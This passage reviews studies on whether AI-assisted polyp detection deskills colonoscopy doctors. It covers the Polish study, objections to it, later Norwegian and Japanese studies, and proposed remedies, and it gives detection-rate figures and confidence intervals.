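Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, in random order. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those performed on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

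| Period | AI during the procedure | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI was marking polyps.

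#### Objections to the Polish study

The random order of AI days makes the second and third rows comparable, but the main result compares the first and second rows, which come from different months. No centre went without AI throughout, so the study can't show whether the rate would have fallen anyway.

The two periods also differed because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have worked faster. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

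The detection rate with AI also raises doubts. A review of 20 randomised trials found that AI increased detection by 8.1 points on average, so one would expect the rate with AI to be well above the old unaided rate. Instead it was 3 points lower, although this difference was not significant. Doctors may have become less careful even when the AI was on, but a simpler explanation is that there were fewer adenomas to find.

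The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate fell by 15 points among the five female doctors and by a non-significant 3 points among the 14 male doctors. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort instead of just losing skill. If a machine watches for polyps, a doctor can concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel wall. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the ability to work without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses,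 not to settle the question.

### Later colonoscopy studies

The closest follow-up is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, and classed doctors as experienced if they had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

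| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. The 4-point rise among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

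This result weakens the case for lasting skill loss but doesn't refute the Polish finding. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, and the two studies counted different things. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days when their performance was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary.

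The inexperienced doctors also gained experience during the study. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase took place about 17 months after those in the first. The extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. Only a comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI could rule this out.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. They followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors with high initial detection rates improved, and those with low initial rates stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. The editorial also says the Polish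 decline occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, although all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) interprets the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This would be a problem with using the AI rather than a loss of skill. Since the study didn't assign patients at random, the patients in the rooms with and without AI may also have differed.

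One study suggests that AI can help people build the skill in the first place. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training taught doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is less convincing than it looks because it treats 6,000 colonoscopies as independent evidence about the training. With three doctors in each group, one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference.

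### Remedies and their costs

None of these studies tested a remedy by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. Spitzer and colleagues recommend warnings when an explanation may be wrong, but didn't test them. Wu and colleagues limited requests and charged for them, which might discourage heavy use, but everyone with AI had the same rules. The closest thing to a test was giving more informative help, which avoided the apparent loss from low-information help but may have left weaker solvers further behind.

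For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish centres were already doing something similar, since 47% of the colonoscopies in the second period took place without AI. If the decline was real, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback on missed polyps might work better than the usual work doctors did on the AI-free days.

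Switching the AI off also has a downside for patients. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If practice without AI returned them to the earlier rate, they would miss polyps in about 8 more patients out of every 100. Practising on recorded videos or in a simulator would avoid this, though it would take doctors' time. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

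Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible remedy, and van de Sande and colleagues want systems to show the visual basis for each box. A doctor who learned why the system marked a fold of tissue might be better at finding the next polyp without it. None of the colonoscopy studies compared boxes with and without explanations. Adding explanations would also introduce the problem from the building experiment, because a box can correctly mark a polyp while its explanation names the wrong feature.
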